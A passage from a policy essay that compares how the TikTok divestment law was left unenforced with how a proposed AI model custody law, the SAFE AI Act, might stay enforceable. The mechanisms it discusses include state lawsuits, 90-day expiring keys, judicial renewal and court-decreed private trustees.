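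The delays had some merit, because strict enforcement would have closed a very popular app and the extra time produced the sale that Congress wanted. The threat of penalties also had some effect, since Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their stores until February 2025. But companies learned from the delays that a President can set aside a deadline when enforcing it would be unpopular. The same could easily happen to a custody law if the custodian had to shut down a model that millions of people used at work.

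Only the Attorney General could enforce the TikTok law, so one official's decision was enough to suspend it. A custody law could let states sue as well, although the administration would probably resist that, as it did with TikTok. Smaller penalties, such as a two-week delay to a training run, would also help keep the law enforced.

Congress could also require a model to stop running when officials do nothing. TikTok stayed online in 2025 while the government waited. Under this rule, a custodian's keys would expire every 90 days unless the inspector renewed them. This would be too harsh for a service that hospitals rely on, but reasonable for new training runs and for the developer's internal use of unreleased models. A judge would need the power to order a renewal, because the inspector could otherwise block a developer by being slow.

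The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to apply. Open-weight models currently trail the best closed ones by several months, so anyone could probably download models as good as today's best before most of the rules applied.

A President could still order a government custodian to ignore an expired key. Giving that order to a private trustee acting under a court decree, like the children's privacy decree that a judge declined to end for TikTok, would be harder.
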